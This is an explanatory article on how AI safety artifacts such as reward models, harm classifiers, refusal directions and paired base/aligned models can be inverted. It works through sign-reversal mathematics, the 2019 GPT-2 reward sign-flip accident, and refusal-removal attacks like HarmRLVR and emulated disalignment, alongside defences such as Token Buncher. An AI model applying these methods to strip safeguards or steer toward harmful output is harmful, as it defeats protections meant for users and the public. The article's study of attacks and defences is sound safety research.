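# Safety Tools for AI That Can Be Reversed to Cause Harm

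## What safety artifacts contain and how they can be reversed

A safety artifact is a dataset, model, vector or tool made to keep an AI system from causing harm. The main kinds are reward models, preference datasets, harm classifiers, refusal directions, unlearned models and red-team generators. Most come from work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers often publish them so that others can check and reuse the work. Inversion is the use of a safety artifact for the opposite of its purpose. It is possible because an artifact that steers a system away from harm must contain some information about what is harmful, and someone who wants to cause harm can use that information too. How well inversion works varies considerably between artifacts.

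### From base model to aligned model

A language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, answered the same words in two sentences and stopped. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that base models also reproduce the misinformation and toxicity in their training text, since nothing in the prediction objective discourages it.

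An aligned model is a base model trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The standard method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers first fine-tune the base model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case questions with good answers. Next they ask people which of two replies is better and train a reward model to predict those judgments. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring replies more likely.

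Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's score as its output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it was before this stage. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty is needed because, without it, the best possible solution is a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply.

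A model can be helpful without refusing harmful requests. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) recount in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester who used the version between the two rounds reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however vicious. So the refusals are, at least in part, a later addition to a system that already works without them, which makes removing them attractive to an attacker.

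### What each artifact is

A preference dataset consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked. A reward model turns such judgments into a number: given a prompt and a reply, it returns a score for how much people, or a set of written principles, would approve. The usual way to fit one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert sets out as follows. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

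P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, whether those choices are safe or harmful. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so swapping the labels in every pair makes the same procedure fit the same scorer with its sign reversed.

The dataset can also be used without a reward model. A common method called direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The pairs also include the full text of the rejected replies. Lambert cautions that the chosen reply only has to be better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

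A harm classifier scores the harmfulness of text or other objects, such as molecules. Developers often run one on a chatbot's incoming requests, its replies or both, and block whatever scores too high. A high score from a good harm classifier should indicate only danger, whereas a low score from a reward model can also mean that a reply is rude, false or dull.

A refusal direction, by contrast, is a vector inside one particular model. As a language model processes text, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, called activations. According to *The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024), the state just before a neutral answer and the state just before a slanted one differ by roughly the same offset whatever the prompt. This can be written v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c, where x is the prompt, v(x) is the state before the neutral answer, v⁺(x) is the state before the slanted one,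 and the steering vector c does not depend on x. Adding c to the state pushes the model toward the slanted answer, and subtracting it pushes the other way. The refusal direction is the direction of this kind that largely governs whether a model refuses.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data, such as private records or material on weapons. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and the result is called an unlearned model. This definition covers only behavior, so an unlearned model may stop producing a fact while its weights still hold it.

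A red-team generator is a model trained to write inputs that make other models fail, so that developers can find and fix the failures. These inputs are attacks from the start, and whether they protect anyone depends on who receives them and what the recipient does next.

### Why the information works in both directions

West and Aydin write that "knowing what's good requires knowing what's bad, and vice versa." They also argue that alignment training separates "good versus bad" from everything else the model represents, and that the cleaner the separation, the easier it becomes to flip the model from good to bad without changing its other abilities. Better alignment would then make misalignment easier. Their article is an opinion piece without experiments, so this stronger claim needs evidence for each artifact. The first claim needs much less evidence, because a score that ranks replies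 by harm can be used to pick either the least harmful or the most harmful.

A version of this idea appeared earlier in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 wiki entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky about hypothetical AI systems far more powerful than today's. Yudkowsky observes that a single sign error would turn a machine built to maximise V, a complete description of human values, into one that maximises −V. He proposes leaving some information out of V. If the people who label outcomes give "everyone dies" and "worse than death" the same bad score, a system with its sign flipped cannot tell which is worse. This suggests that for ordinary scorers, too, the detail of the labels matters as much as their subject. A classifier that outputs only "allowed" or "not allowed" gives an attacker less information than one that grades danger on a fine scale.

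### Four forms of inversion

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. The model drafts three replies, and a reward model scores them:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| A. Talk to the neighbour, and try a mediation service if that fails | 2.1 |
| B. Buy earplugs | 0.4 |
| C. Hurt the dog | −3.0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean that people would prefer A to B about 85% of the time and A to C more than 99% of the time. A developer who wants the best answer can use best-of-N sampling, which means generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score, in this case A. Someone who keeps the reply with the lowest score gets C. Both procedures use the same three replies and three calls to the reward model, and differ only in whether they select the maximum or the minimum score.

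This is sign reversal, which means minimising a score that an artifact was built to maximise, or maximising one it was built to minimise. The example makes the attack look easier than it might be. Among three coherent candidates, the lowest score falls on the harmful one, but among thousands it might fall on gibberish, which people also dislike. A harm classifier is less prone to this problem, and the best-known sign reversal involved one. In a drug-discovery experiment, researchers had their software seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them as it normally did.

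Deletion means using an artifact to find and remove a safeguard. For example, someone who knows a model's refusal direction can remove the component along that direction from the model's activations, so that the model complies with requests it used to refuse.

Read-out means using an artifact to recover the harmful or private content it was made to suppress. For example, someone could compare a model before and after unlearning to infer what the forget set contained.

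In retargeting, the attacker keeps a safety method but changes its goal. A government could train a chatbot to refuse questions about a massacre with the same method that others use to make it refuse questions about bombs, a danger that Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, document for alignment methods in general. Retargeting differs somewhat from the other forms because the attacker uses the control an artifact gives over a system, not the information about harm it contains. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that catastrophic misuse of advanced AI would be extremely hard without any alignment, since alignment techniques make a system predictable enough to be useful to anyone. Guest and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "bad principal problem", in which making a system more obedient makes matters worse if the party it obeys means harm.

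Which of these an attacker can attempt depends on their access. Some developers release open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and change. Someone with the weights can inspect activations, retrain the model or remove parts of it. A user with access only to output probabilities can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token but cannot change the model. A user with only query access can send inputs and see the results. To reverse a dataset, an attacker needs only a copy of the file, not access to a model. Gated access is a middle option between publishing and withholding, in which the developer releases an artifact only to applicants it has identified or vetted.

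| Artifact | What it encodes | Forms of inversion | Access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | How much people would approve of a reply | Sign reversal; retargeting to other preferences | Queries that return a score; weights to refit it |
| Preference dataset | Which of two replies is better, with the text of both | Sign reversal by swapping labels; read-out of rejected replies; retargeting by relabelling | The data |
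| Harm classifier | How harmful a text or other object is | Sign reversal; retargeting to other forbidden content | Queries that return a score; weights to retrain it |
| Refusal direction | Where in a model's activations refusal lies | Deletion; retargeting to refusals on chosen topics | Weights |
| Unlearned model | Traces of the forget set, and its difference from the original model | Read-out; retargeting to erase other knowledge | Queries for what remains; output probabilities or weights for closer comparison |
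| Red-team generator | Which inputs make models fail | Read-out of stored attacks; retargeting from repair to exploitation | Queries, or the data it has already produced |

People can also obtain a reward model that no one has released. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between an aligned model's output log probabilities and its base model's as a safety score. Anyone who can see both models' probabilities can compute this score and reverse its sign.

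### Two limits

A scorer can only select from what a generator can produce. If none of the three drafts about the dog had been cruel, no rule for choosing among them would have yielded a cruel one. The same holds when a person trains on the scores. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is

π*(x) = (1/Z) · π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the probability the starting model gives to text x, r(x) is its reward, β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Reversing the sign of r changes the last factor and leaves π₀ where it was. Take β = 1 and suppose the starting model writes reply C once for every thousand times it writes A. The scores differ by 5.1, so sign-reversed training multiplies the odds of C by e^5.1, about 164, and C now appears about once for every six A's. Had the starting model given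 C no probability at all, the multiplication would have produced nothing.

Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on how much training is needed. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a puzzle game where a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it, and the runs made it even rarer. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. Models could also apply the switch where they had never tried it. In one run, the model never tried switching on one of the nine puzzle rules during training, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage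 points because it had learned the general habit from the other rules. These models had at most 85 million parameters and trained without a KL penalty, so the thresholds will not carry over to a chatbot, though the all-or-nothing dependence on early successes may.

Studies of ordinary language models disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave a large advantage when a model had few attempts at each question, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The training had mostly made the model's existing knowledge easier to retrieve and had added few new facts. On reasoning problems, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that standard training left models, on average,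 slightly below their base models at 256 attempts, but that a curriculum aimed at the edge of a model's ability did extend what the model could solve. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work on each side and treats the question as unsettled. A reversed scorer is therefore probably good at bringing out harmful material a generator already tends to produce, and poor at supplying expertise the generator lacks. An attacker could, however, pair the scorer with a better generator.

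The other limit is marginal uplift, which is what an artifact adds to what an attacker could already do without it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, an open-weight family from Meta, the size of the uplift depends heavily on the comparison. Their combination of the base and aligned models gave harmful replies 37.0% of the time, averaged over their tests, while the aligned model alone gave them 2.1% of the time, even when told to misbehave. But an attacker who can run the combination already has the base model, which alone reached 21.3% with the same instruction. A variant of the method that used only the base model reached 28.0%. The aligned model therefore added about 9 points over the best alternative tested without it.

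In the barking dog example, a scorer provides almost no uplift, since anyone can read three replies and pick the cruel one. It starts to help when there are too many candidates to read, or when a person can't recognize the harm by looking, as with molecules.

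## Reward models with the sign reversed

It is possible to work out exactly what training on a reversed reward model would produce, at least in the ideal case where training finds the best available solution. A developer who trains a language model π against a reward model r, starting from a reference model π_ref, looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a reply sampled from π, E[r(y)] is the average reward of such replies, and β is again the strength of the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π moves toward replies that are rare under π_ref. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of human preference data to language models, trained with this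 objective and stated the optimum that Korbak and colleagues later analysed:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving the second formula for r and substituting the result into the first gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J.

Nothing in this argument requires r to measure something good, so the reversed model has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(−r(y)/β).

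### A worked example

In this example, β = 1 and a base model responds to a request with a helpful reply (A), a bland one (B) or a harmful one (C).

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | After alignment | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 75% | 18% |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 25% | 45% |
| C | 0.05 | −2 | 0.4% | 37% |

For alignment, the unnormalised weights are 0.50·e¹ = 1.359, 0.45·e⁰ = 0.45 and 0.05·e⁻² = 0.007. Dividing each by their sum gives the fourth column. For reversal, the unnormalised weights are 0.50·e⁻¹ = 0.184, 0.45·e⁰ = 0.45 and 0.05·e² = 0.369.

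Reversal makes the harmful reply about seven times as common as in the base model, but the bland reply is still the most likely. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), the harmful reply becomes the most likely, with a probability of 84%. With a stronger penalty (β = 2), its probability is only 15%. A reply with zero probability in the base model stays at zero under any penalty.

An aligned model normally keeps some probability of giving harmful replies. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that once training with a KL penalty has nearly converged, making bad outputs even less likely should lower average reward somewhat. Reversed training can build on the probability that remains.

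The result also depends on the starting model. If an attacker has only the aligned model and uses it as the reference, reversed training with the same β leads back to the base model, with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, because multiplying by exp(−r/β) cancels the factor that alignment introduced. To get a model worse than the base, the attacker has to weaken the penalty or repeat the process. The same algebra allowed Zhou and colleagues to recover a safety score from a pair of models.

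### The GPT-2 accident

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with the sign of its reward reversed. Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, then OpenAI's main language model, to continue passages of fiction in a chosen style. For the sentiment task, hired labelers read four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices.

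OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how a reorganisation of code, which should have left its behaviour unchanged, introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model began to optimise for negative sentiment. Because labelers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The text stayed fluent, and the post calls it "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line, could have prevented the accident by allowing any labeler to halt the run.

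According to the post, flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but the language stayed natural because the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This detail is harder to interpret. In the correct code, training maximised r − β·log(π/π_ref). If both terms simply change sign, training maximises −r + β·log(π/π_ref), which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary text. Because the divergence is a convex function of π, the best solution is a model that always writes the same text, the one with the highest value of −r(y) + β·log(1/π_ref(y)). That text would have a low reward and a very low probability under the reference model.

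In the worked example with β = 1, replies A, B and C get values of −0.3, 0.8 and 5.0. A random string with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of −8 gets 21.8, far more than any of the three replies. Under the literal reading, OpenAI's model should therefore have produced gibberish, but it produced fluent prose.

The effective objective was therefore probably −r with the penalty still restraining the model. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the faulty code. One way to arrive at it is for the bug to flip the KL term where the code computed it, and then to flip the whole reward, penalty included:

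−(r + β·log(π/π_ref)) = −r − β·log(π/π_ref).

The KL term changes sign twice and so keeps its original sign, while r changes sign once. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, proposes the same mechanism and also presents it as a conjecture. The mechanism is also consistent with the post's remark that a flipped reward would "usually" end in incoherence, since flipping only the total would have turned the penalty into a reward for strangeness.

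For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty weight β automatically, raising it whenever the divergence from the reference model exceeded a target. If the faulty run used this controller with a wrong-signed penalty, greater divergence would have raised β, which would have increased the reward for diverging further.

The video script also describes a feedback loop. In some of these experiments, the team kept collecting labels during training and refitted the reward model to them. Labelers who marked explicit text down would have made the reward model better at identifying what to avoid, and the flipped sign would have trained the language model to produce it. OpenAI does not describe such a loop, but it suggests that a labeler could have stopped the run, which implies that labelers were seeing the output at the time.

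The accident is good evidence that a reversed reward can produce coherent, targeted bad text, but weaker evidence about how dangerous a reversed reward can be. "Maximally bad" meant the bottom of one scale, which measured the cheerfulness of fiction and had an added instruction about sexual content. The flipped model produced the kind of text that instruction singled out, and a different instruction would probably have given a different result.

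### Why weakly restrained reversal gives gibberish

Optimising a reward model risks producing incoherent text whether or not the sign is reversed. Ziegler and colleagues note that optimising even a positive-sentiment score without a constraint would produce incoherent continuations. They trained the reward model on text sampled from the reference model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. An unconstrained optimiser will find strings where those scores are extreme. In the style tasks, the labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

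Reversal adds a simpler reason. People dislike gibberish too, so a reversed reward model favors it. Whether gibberish displaces harmful text then depends on β. Suppose the worked example also includes the random string from above, with its base probability of one in a million and its reward of −8. After reversal with β = 1, the string takes 0.3% of the probability and the harmful reply keeps 37%. With β = 0.5, the string takes 73% and the harmful reply 22%. With β = 0.25, the string takes practically all of it. Reversing an ordinary reward model therefore produces fluent harmful text only at intermediate penalties, because a strong penalty keeps the model close to where it started and a weak one lets it produce gibberish. The width of this intermediate range depends on how far below the harmful replies the original reward model scores gibberish.

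### What real reward models score lowest

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked directly at which responses reward models score lowest. They used ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Some vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000.

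A 2-billion-parameter model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected replies in the training data.

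The lowest-scoring answers were more often junk when they were longer. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the worst single tokens scored around −9.6. The researchers also used an optimisation method to search for low-scoring answers of several tokens. The lowest three-token answers to the positively worded questions scored below −12 and consisted of code fragments. The longest strings, found with a slightly different question, scored as low as about −17 and also consisted of code fragments. An unrestrained optimiser that minimised this model's score would probably produce similar junk rather than anything a malicious person could use.

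The low end also carries less information than the high end. All ten models gave most tokens fairly low scores and a small number much higher ones. The researchers compared the models' rankings with votes from 12,515 users of a website that ranks things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.19 for the hundred items that users ranked highest and 0.08 for the hundred they ranked lowest. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because raters are usually asked which reply is better and never which is worse.

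The study also confirms that a low score does not necessarily mean harm. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the models did not simply reverse the ranking, because they rated many tokens as bad answers to both questions.

These results weaken the claim that a reward model contains a ready-made guide to harm, but they do not refute it. Christian and colleagues scored isolated tokens and optimised strings, without a reference model to keep the text close to ordinary language. A KL penalty rules out most of the code debris, since a normal model almost never writes it, and the choice is then among fluent replies. The GPT-2 accident happened under such a penalty. Reward models also differ considerably. The average τ between two of them on the website's items was 0.55, so a result from one reversed model may not hold for another.

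### Rewarding harmful compliance directly

An attacker can avoid rewarding the gibberish that a reward model scores lowest by choosing a scorer that gives harmful replies the highest scores. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which normally rewards a reply for passing an objective check, such as getting a maths problem right. In their version, a general-purpose language model was given a harmful request and a reply, and graded how fully the reply complied. This grade is a model's judgement rather than an objective check, but it doesn't reward gibberish, because gibberish doesn't comply with the request.

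This amounts to reversing the sign of a harm judge's grades. A developer could use the same grades to train refusals, as Liu and colleagues later did.

The researchers attacked five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama. They gave each model 820 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. A different language model rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The average rating after the attack was 4.94, and the success rate was 96.01%.

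These figures overstate how much the judge adds, because attackers could already use ordinary fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers. The same group tested that method too. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, the share of replies with the top harm rating was 8.9% for the unmodified models, 85.0% for the fine-tuned ones and 96.0% for those trained with the judge. The judge mainly saves an attacker the work of obtaining harmful answers to train on, since this attack needs only a small set of harmful requests.

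Training with the judge may also damage the model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Llama-3's accuracy on a set of ordinary classification and maths tasks was 78% before the attack, 66% after fine-tuning and 81% after training with the judge. But Llama-3.1 fell from 81% to 67% with fine-tuning and to 75% with the judge, and the two methods did about equally well on the other three models.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, found a clearer difference between reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they took a small existing model that could flag unsafe replies, having been trained on safe and unsafe question-and-answer pairs, and used its scores to reward harmful replies instead. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning strong enough to break most refusals cut accuracy on school maths problems from 89% to between 33% and 49%, while reinforcement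 learning left it at 89%. On a test of hazardous specialist knowledge with openly malicious wording, the model attacked with reinforcement learning answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% before the attack and 52% for the best fine-tuned version. The attack supplied requests and scores but no answers, so most of the gain presumably came from removing refusals and not from new knowledge.

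A KL penalty tied to the aligned model gave little protection in Liu and colleagues' tests. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time without the penalty and 94% or 87% of the time with it, depending on where the penalty appeared in the training objective. The penalty slows movement away from the safe model, but these results are compatible with the formula for the optimum, in which the exponential term can outweigh a low starting probability if β is small.

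In *HarmRLVR*, Liu and colleagues also tried to make models safer by reversing the judge's grades, so that refusals earned the highest reward, and training on the same requests. This cut the rate of fully harmful replies from 29% to 0.4% in the distilled DeepSeek model, which had received no dedicated safety training. In the Llama-3 model they had already attacked, the rate fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks dropped from 81% to 53%.

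The researchers call this a fundamental asymmetry between breaking alignment and restoring it. The evidence for such a general claim is thin, because it comes from one attacked model and one method of repair. Part of the explanation is probably that reinforcement learning needs some refusals to reinforce, and the attack had made them very rare. Projecting the changes in the same model's weights back toward a safe region worked better, lowering the harmfulness rating from 4.96 to 3.33 with little loss of accuracy.

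### Defences that remove the signal

Two defences exploit this dependence on variety. In the algorithm that most of these attacks use, the model writes several replies to the same request, and training reinforces each one according to its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If all the replies earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each and the model learns nothing from them. The defender therefore tries to make a model's replies to harmful requests so alike that any reward function would score them equally.

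Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, trains models to give refusals that are as short and uninformative as possible, a method called Reward Neutralization. Such refusals give an attacker's scorer no basis for rating one above another, as it could if they explained the danger or suggested alternatives. Cao tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, using 20 requests each on biochemical hazards and cybercrime that were absent from the defence training. A scorer rated harmfulness from 0 to 10 throughout malicious training.

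| Model | Undefended, 50 steps | Undefended, 200 steps | Defended, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The defended models held up well by this measure, but its weakness is that it was the same reward the attack was maximising. A sample answer from an undefended model late in the attack is a repetitive jumble of vague chemical phrases, which suggests that a high score did not always mean usable instructions. The defended model's sample is a broken sentence rather than a clean refusal, so the attack had evidently changed that model too, even though it had not made it harmful. The experiments also do not establish how the defence affects ordinary work.

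Cao's method needs separate training for every category of harm, so a category that the developer overlooked would have no protection. Cao does not claim that the method stops all attacks that use reinforcement learning.

Token Buncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, aims for broader coverage. It works on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p(v)·log p(v),

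where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the training gradient, which determines how far each step can move the model, is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy. A model that is almost certain of its refusal therefore gives an attacker very little to work with.

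The first attempt minimised entropy directly on a set of harmful requests. This helped only moderately, cutting the share of unsafe replies from an attacked Qwen2.5-7B from 79% to 42% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of dangerous requests. The low entropy did not carry over to all of the attacker's requests. The final version uses reinforcement learning with low entropy as the reward, so that the model trains on the varied replies it produces. A KL penalty keeps its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

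Token Buncher also deliberately adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Even a model that is nearly certain to refuse gives these tokens tiny probabilities, and the pattern among them can preserve the beginnings of a harmful answer. An attack that raises these probabilities also amplifies the noise, so the model's replies become nonsense. When training on a reversed reward fails without this defence, it is usually in the same way.

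Feng and colleagues tested Token Buncher on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B against attacks using four reinforcement learning algorithms. After the attacks, undefended models gave unsafe replies to between 43% and 57% of the requests in HarmBench, a broader benchmark, and to between 68% and 86% of those in StrongREJECT. With Token Buncher, neither figure exceeded 2%. Models with four earlier defences, designed against ordinary fine-tuning, still gave unsafe replies to between 27% and 65% of HarmBench requests. On the test of hazardous knowledge, models protected by Token Buncher scored between 3% and 11% after an attack, and undefended ones between 41% and 65%. Token Buncher slightly reduced performance in normal use. Qwen2.5-7B's score on school maths fell from 89.4% to 87.6%, and the share of safe requests it answered on a test of excessive refusal fell from 98.4% to 96.0%.

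In the main tests, the attack and the defence drew their requests from the same public dataset, which favours the defender. When the attacker's requests differed markedly from those used in the defence, unsafe replies rose to about 14% on both benchmarks. That is still far below the rate for an undefended model, but more than ten times the usual rate with Token Buncher. The defence also assumes an attacker who has the resources for fine-tuning but not for longer retraining. Because it targets reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues recommend combining it with a separate defence against fine-tuning on harmful examples. For a model with open weights, both defences have to be in place before release, because the developer cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded.

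### Objectives that are safer to negate

Reward Neutralization and Token Buncher protect a particular model, but someone who has the scorer can still use it against another. An older proposal, found in Yudkowsky's entry on hyperexistential risk (the risk of outcomes worse than human extinction), would change the objective so that reversing its sign does not direct the AI toward the worst outcome. The change is meant to guard against sign errors and also against blackmail, since the most effective threat against a machine that cares about V, the complete description of human values, is to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest.

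Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, so that the machine maximises V + W, where W gives the lowest value of all to some trivial event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign were flipped, the machine would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which would be catastrophic but no worse than extinction. Yudkowsky rejects this version because a machine able to revise its own goals would realise that nobody would ever cause the event if W did not mention it, and would leave W out of its successor. Choosing an event that already happens occasionally might avoid the problem, provided that W had too little weight for the machine to devote all its effort to preventing the event.

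Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of early systems. They would carry out limited tasks, have only the kinds of effect on the world that their operators had approved, and not be designed to learn human values in general. He does not think systems can be kept equally far from causing extinction, because any machine powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that destroys it. Outcomes worse than extinction are much narrower targets, so it should be easier to stay far away from them.

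Readers of the entry raised two objections that also apply to ordinary reward models. One is that value is relative. To learn that people value being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with pain, so any method of learning what people want should yield just as much information about what they do not want. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, learns only differences between replies. Yudkowsky partly answers this objection by giving the worst outcomes a shared label, which keeps comparisons among them out of the data, but he concedes that a system might still infer them.

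The other objection is that a system without this information will not care about it. It would be indifferent between extinction and something worse, and it could not understand why a severely ill person might beg to die.

The worked example gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. If the labelers had given the harmful reply C the same reward as the bland reply B, namely 0, reversal with β = 1 would give C only 7% of the probability instead of 37%. But normal alignment would leave C at 2.7% instead of 0.4%, so ordinary users would see the harmful reply about seven times as often. A developer who scores harmful and bland replies the same therefore loses some everyday safety to limit the harm from a reversal, which is rarer.

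A decoy looks better by the same arithmetic. Suppose one percentage point of base probability moves from reply A to a harmless, fluent sentence with a reward of −8. Normal alignment makes that sentence extremely rare. Reversal gives it 97%, and C falls to about 1%. The decoy has to be fluent because a KL penalty would suppress gibberish. Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting decoys does not apply to today's reward models, because they do not rewrite their own goals. A decoy would still do little to stop a deliberate attack. Someone who reversed the model and kept seeing the same harmless sentence could give it a neutral score and start over, whereas in an accident like OpenAI's nobody is awake to do so.

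## Base and aligned models released together

Developers of open models often publish a base model and its aligned version side by side, as Meta did with Llama-2. Anyone who downloads both also gets an approximate copy of the reward that turned one into the other, even if the developer kept the reward model private. This follows from the formula for the ideal result of reward training, with the base model as the reference. Solving it for r gives

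r(y) = β · [log π_aligned(y) − log π_base(y)] + β · log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the reply, so the last term shifts the scores of all replies to a prompt by the same amount and doesn't affect how they compare.

Zhou and colleagues built emulated disalignment on this identity. Suppose an attacker wanted to train the base model to minimise the recovered reward. With β set to 1, and with α for the weight of the reward against the KL penalty, the ideal result would be

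π_reversed(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(−α · r(y)) ∝ π_base(y)^(α+1) / π_aligned(y)^α,

where ∝ means "proportional to". The last expression contains only the two published models, so the attacker can skip the training and sample from this distribution directly. With α = 0 it is just the base model.

The three-reply example confirms the algebra. The table uses its base and aligned probabilities, with α = 1.

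| Reply | Base | Aligned | log(aligned/base) | base²/aligned | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helpful) | 0.50 | 0.749 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 18% |
| B (bland) | 0.45 | 0.248 | −0.60 | 0.82 | 45% |
| C (harmful) | 0.05 | 0.0037 | −2.60 | 0.67 | 37% |

The log differences are the original rewards of 1, 0 and −2, each lowered by 0.60. The last column matches the result of training on the reversed reward. Setting α = 2 gives reply C a probability of 84%, as halving the KL penalty did.

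### What the recovered reward contains

Real training never quite reaches the ideal result, and an aligned model differs from its base in more than safety. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that under mild conditions any two models define a reward in this way. They asked chat models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Google's Gemma 2 family to name the greatest thing ever in one word. In all 21 pairings, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love". Nobody trained Gemma to become Llama, so such a score describes how two models differ and not necessarily what a developer rewarded.

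Much of the difference between an aligned model and its base model lies at the start of a reply. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the KL divergence between aligned and base 8-billion-parameter Llama models on harmful requests. The divergence fell from about 1.8 in the first few tokens to about 0.5 after about twenty tokens. The tokens that the base model favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Reversal therefore restores much of the base model's style along with the content that alignment suppressed.

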